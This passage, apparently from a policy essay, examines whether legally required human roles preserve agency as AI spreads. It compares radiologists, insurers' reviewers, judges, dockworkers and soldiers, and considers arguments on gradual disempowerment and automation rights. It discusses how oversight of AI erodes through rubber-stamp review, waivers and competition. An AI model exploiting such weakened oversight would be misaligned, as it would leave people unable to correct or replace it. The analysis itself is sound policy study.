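Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that people will soon stop being needed. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. In his slides on their work, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up their view of labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

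If they are right, employers would want to fill many of the required roles anyway. A company that has to pay for its software's mistakes needs somebody to decide what the software should do and to notice when it goes wrong. People would keep their leverage because they were useful, and the law would matter mainly where a company could make others pay for its mistakes.

Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. It has hired 55 percent more radiologists since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them, a prediction he later withdrew. This is good evidence that hospitals can adopt a lot of AI without cutting staff. It doesn't show how many radiologists a hospital would keep if software could do the whole job and no rule required a doctor to make the diagnosis.

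People whose job is to control AI may also have little actual control over it. Radiologists in the mammography experiment often accepted wrong suggestions, and experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent often let it run without approving each action. Millions of people could spend their days watching AI systems and rarely change what the systems do. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is stronger if control includes setting the system's goals, limiting what it can access and shutting it down, because someone who does these things may have more power than a reviewer who approves 400 cases a day.

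Their view excludes "superintelligent" AI, a concept they consider incoherent as usually defined. Excluding it doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument depends only on AI being a cheaper substitute for people in most roles. The two sides would predict different outcomes for a company whose AI system made fewer mistakes than its human supervisors. Competition would push such a company to remove the supervisors, unless the law or its customers stopped it.

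### When the machine decides better

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, objects that requiring a human can do harm. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) notes that lawmakers often require a human in important decisions but almost never require a machine, even where the machine performs better. She proposes a right to demand automation and a duty to provide it in such cases.

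She would compare people and machines on six points:

- how well they perform, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how many people they can serve
- how well anyone can explain their decisions
- how easily others can trace their failures
- how much they can improve
- who is liable for their mistakes

Lobel thinks critics list a machine's faults without comparing them with those of humans. Doctors and judges, for example, can't always explain their decisions either. She supports the vetoes of California's truck bills, partly because a human who overrides a safe truck could cause a crash. She treats job losses as a separate problem that governments should address through retraining, taxes and social welfare.

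Aviation already has a rule of the kind she wants. Aircraft that fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical distance between them must use autopilot to hold their altitude. Machines do this better than people, and nobody has a good reason to want a pilot to do it by hand. Pilots are still required in the cockpit for other tasks.

Lobel's case is strongest where people agree on what counts as a good result, such as fewer crashes or fewer missed cancers. Even there, the comparison has to include the machine's mistakes. Lobel cites an official estimate that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes, but that figure doesn't measure how many crashes self-driving vehicles would cause. People disagree about what would make a criminal sentence or a child custody decision better, and whoever designs the system chooses the standard.

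The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) cites a 2022 White House document that claimed a right to a human decision. The document said people should be able to choose a human alternative to an automated system "where appropriate". Such a right would let a patient choose a doctor without making every other patient pay for one.

Lobel's list should include a seventh point, whether people could still change or replace the machine if they no longer liked its decisions. A hospital that used only software for twenty years might have no doctors left who could tell that the software had become worse. This is a reason to have some people keep practicing the work, but not to require a doctor to repeat every test.

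### The cases compared

The four questions from the opening section apply to each of the main roles: what must the person do, how much time does the rule require, does refusal stop anything, and who can remove the requirement?

| Role | What the person must do | Required time | What happens after a refusal | Who can remove the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer for a company in US federal court | File papers and argue the case | Any hearings, but no minimum for reading papers | The company looks for another lawyer | Congress or the Supreme Court |
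| Doctor who reviews Doctronic's renewals in phase one | Approve each renewal in advance | No minimum | The patient waits until another doctor agrees | Two Utah agencies, in agreement with the company |
| Medical director of an Arizona insurer | Review each medical denial independently | No minimum | The insurer can't deny the claim on medical grounds unless another director will | The state legislature |
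| Inventor named on a US patent | Conceive the invention | No minimum | Usually little, because the employer owns the rights | Congress |
| Director of a Delaware corporation | Manage the business or direct its management | No minimum | The owners choose another director | The state legislature |
| Conductor on a US freight train | Travel with the train and help keep it safe | The whole journey | The railroad replaces one person, but a strike can stop trains | The railroad regulator, Congress or a court |
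| Crane operator at a US East Coast port | Operate or supervise cranes | Every hour the cranes need an operator | The employer replaces one person, but a strike can close ports | The union and the employers together |
| US federal judge | Decide the case | No minimum | The party doesn't get the ruling, unless a higher court disagrees | Probably only a constitutional amendment |
| Witness to an event | Say what she saw or heard | As long as her evidence takes | A court can usually order her to testify | Nobody else can supply her memory |
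| Soldier | Carry out lawful orders | The whole operation | One soldier risks prison, but many can stop the operation | The government, by automating the job |

The time a role requires doesn't determine how much power it carries. Conductors have to be present for the whole journey but have little power individually, while a judge can block a government policy after one afternoon's reading. Soldiers also differ from the others because armies have mostly relied on a practical need for them, not a law that requires them.

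### How a requirement weakens

A requirement can lose its effect when the required person has less time for each case. Mazur lets English solicitors check a sample of routine claims, and Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. The time per case can fall without anyone deciding to cut it. If an agency's reviewers have 10,000 hours a year between them and 100,000 cases, they can spend six minutes on each. If software increases the number of cases to ten million, the same number of reviewers can spend only 3.6 seconds on each.

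A waiver is easier to get than a new law because fewer people have to agree. Utah's agencies could waive the prescribing rules without a vote in the legislature, and the railroad regulator can approve one-person crews for individual railroads. A waiver can produce useful evidence if the regulator sets a pass mark in advance, as Utah did for Nolla. But the company usually supplies much of the data, and once patients rely on a cheap service, ending the trial takes it away from them.

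People can also avoid a requirement for a human by choosing an alternative it doesn't cover, so the requirement stays in force but applies to fewer decisions. Companies can move customers' disputes to private arbitration, where a judge rarely reviews the reasoning. Someone who wants a business without human directors can form an LLC instead of a corporation, and someone who can't afford a therapist can talk to a general chatbot.

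*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) recommends that courts refuse to accept bargains in which people give up their rights and agree to automated adjudication. It argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off by some calculation. Refusing these bargains would protect employees who have to accept their contract's terms. But it could also stop a tenant from choosing a quick automated decision when she can't wait for a court hearing. A rule that let people choose automation only after a dispute had begun, and appeal to a human afterwards, might protect both.

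Competition weakens requirements even when nobody breaks or changes them. A law firm that only samples its documents can charge less than Garfield Law, which checks them all. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. States also compete for companies. Delaware earns fees from those that register there, so it has a reason to allow AI-run companies that Ohio might forbid.

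How much pressure competition puts on these rules depends on whether the work can move. A business can incorporate in Delaware and operate elsewhere, so the pressure on rules about directors is strong. A train from Chicago to Denver has to run on American track, whatever the crew rules are in Europe. Ports are in between, because an importer can send some cargo through another coast or country. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore be too pessimistic about requirements for local services, but they seem right about armies, because a country that keeps its own rules still has to compete with other countries' armies.

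### When a required role gives people power

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) suggests that delegation reduces people's influence when they come to depend on AI systems and can no longer contest or replace them in practice. By the same reasoning, a required role preserves human agency only if the person in it can understand the matter, refuse safely and stop the process, and if those who would gain from removing the role can't do so alone.

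Many of the weak roles fail as this predicts. Cigna's doctors had no time to understand the claims they refused. A nominee director who objects can lose the post the same day. Doctors can reject Doctronic's renewals during phase one, but the company and two state agencies can agree to move past that phase. Federal judges meet all four parts of the condition better than almost anyone else, and they have real power.

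Some cases don't fit, however:

- Dockworkers don't need to understand a terminal's software to close the port. Understanding matters for people who judge individual cases, but much less for people whose power comes from withholding their labour.
- The officers who refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991 were not safe. Their refusal still worked because several commanders held back at once.
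- Utah's medical board could not stop the Doctronic trial. Its public protest still led to regular meetings with the AI office.
- A government can decide to automate its army without asking its soldiers. Today's soldiers can still refuse orders, because machines can't yet replace most of them.

These cases suggest that the condition combines two questions: whether a role gives people power now, and whether that power will last. The first depends on whether refusing, alone or with others, would change what happens, and the second depends on who can remove the role. People are more likely to refuse when it is safe, though some people refuse even when it isn't. Understanding helps a reviewer or judge refuse the right things.

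The power to stop a process also has to work in practice. OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023, but he soon returned because the staff threatened to leave.

The SCHUFA case is a different kind of exception, because OQ gained leverage over a credit agency without help from anyone in a required role. She had a legal right that she could assert in court herself, so no employee had to refuse on her behalf. Such rights can preserve people's agency where a reviewer would only add a signature, as long as the courts are independent and people can afford to use them.

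### Whose agency

Giving a professional the power to refuse doesn't always give the public more power. Graciela Dela Torre's lawyer refused to reopen her settlement, but she could still go to court without him. Letting him stop her would have shifted control of the case from her to him. The opposing party would probably have preferred that, and it might have spared her a hopeless lawsuit. But the same power would let lawyers keep people with good claims out of court.

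One way to tell whether a required role preserves human agency is to ask who loses when the professional refuses. If an insurer's medical director refuses to deny a claim, the insurer pays and the patient benefits. If every lawyer in town refuses a tenant's case because she can't pay, the landlord benefits. The law reserves a task for professionals in both cases, but the requirement restrains the stronger party only in the insurance case.

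It also matters whom the professional answers to. Soldiers who refuse to attack a parliament protect voters who have no way to give them orders. Dockworkers who strike protect their own jobs and pay, and importers and shoppers bear much of the cost. The strike still preserves the agency of the workers, who are part of the public, but calling it control by the public as a whole would be misleading.

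The public can have more power with fewer professionals. Bibas's proposal to license non-lawyers for simple legal work would weaken lawyers' control and help clients who now have no adviser. The EU's data protection law lets people demand human review of some automated decisions, which gives the choice to the person affected. This works only if the person learns about the decision in time and the reviewer has the authority to reverse it.

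### What delay can buy

Even a role that will eventually disappear may be worth keeping for a while. Kulveit and colleagues call such limits on AI stopgaps but say these may lead to more robust solutions. That depends on whether anyone uses the time to develop them.

Drago and Laine point out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, when it found oil. It could then put its oil income into a fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. They also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with strong democracies beforehand did not. If AI income has similar effects, good institutions would be much easier to build before the money arrives.

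A required role could provide several years to do this. A legislature could use them to give citizens shares in AI companies, to create independent auditors, or to test whether human review catches planted errors. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. They also want governments to measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes, so people can notice a loss of influence before it is hard to reverse.

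Someone has to compare the cost of delay with its benefits. Suppose a requirement costs $2 billion a year for five years. The $10 billion would be well spent if protections built in that time reduced the chance of a $1 trillion loss by more than one percentage point. If nobody built any, the public would have paid $10 billion only for a delay. Most of the burden may also fall on people who had little say in the requirement, such as patients who run out of medicine while they wait for a doctor.

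The time gained by reserving roles for humans has been used with mixed results. US railroads kept firemen on diesel locomotives for decades, and much of the result was that the firemen lost their jobs more slowly. Dockworkers have done better because container royalties pay them for work that machines took over. The EU has instead delayed the protections, postponing oversight duties for many high-risk AI systems until December 2027 while companies continue to use those systems.

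Duvenaud wants better institutions in place before people lose their practical power. Voters and workers would need that power to get the new protections passed, so delaying its loss by a year helps most early on, while politicians still need votes and employers still need staff. A legislature that creates a required role could use the same law to set a deadline for having the protection that will replace it working.
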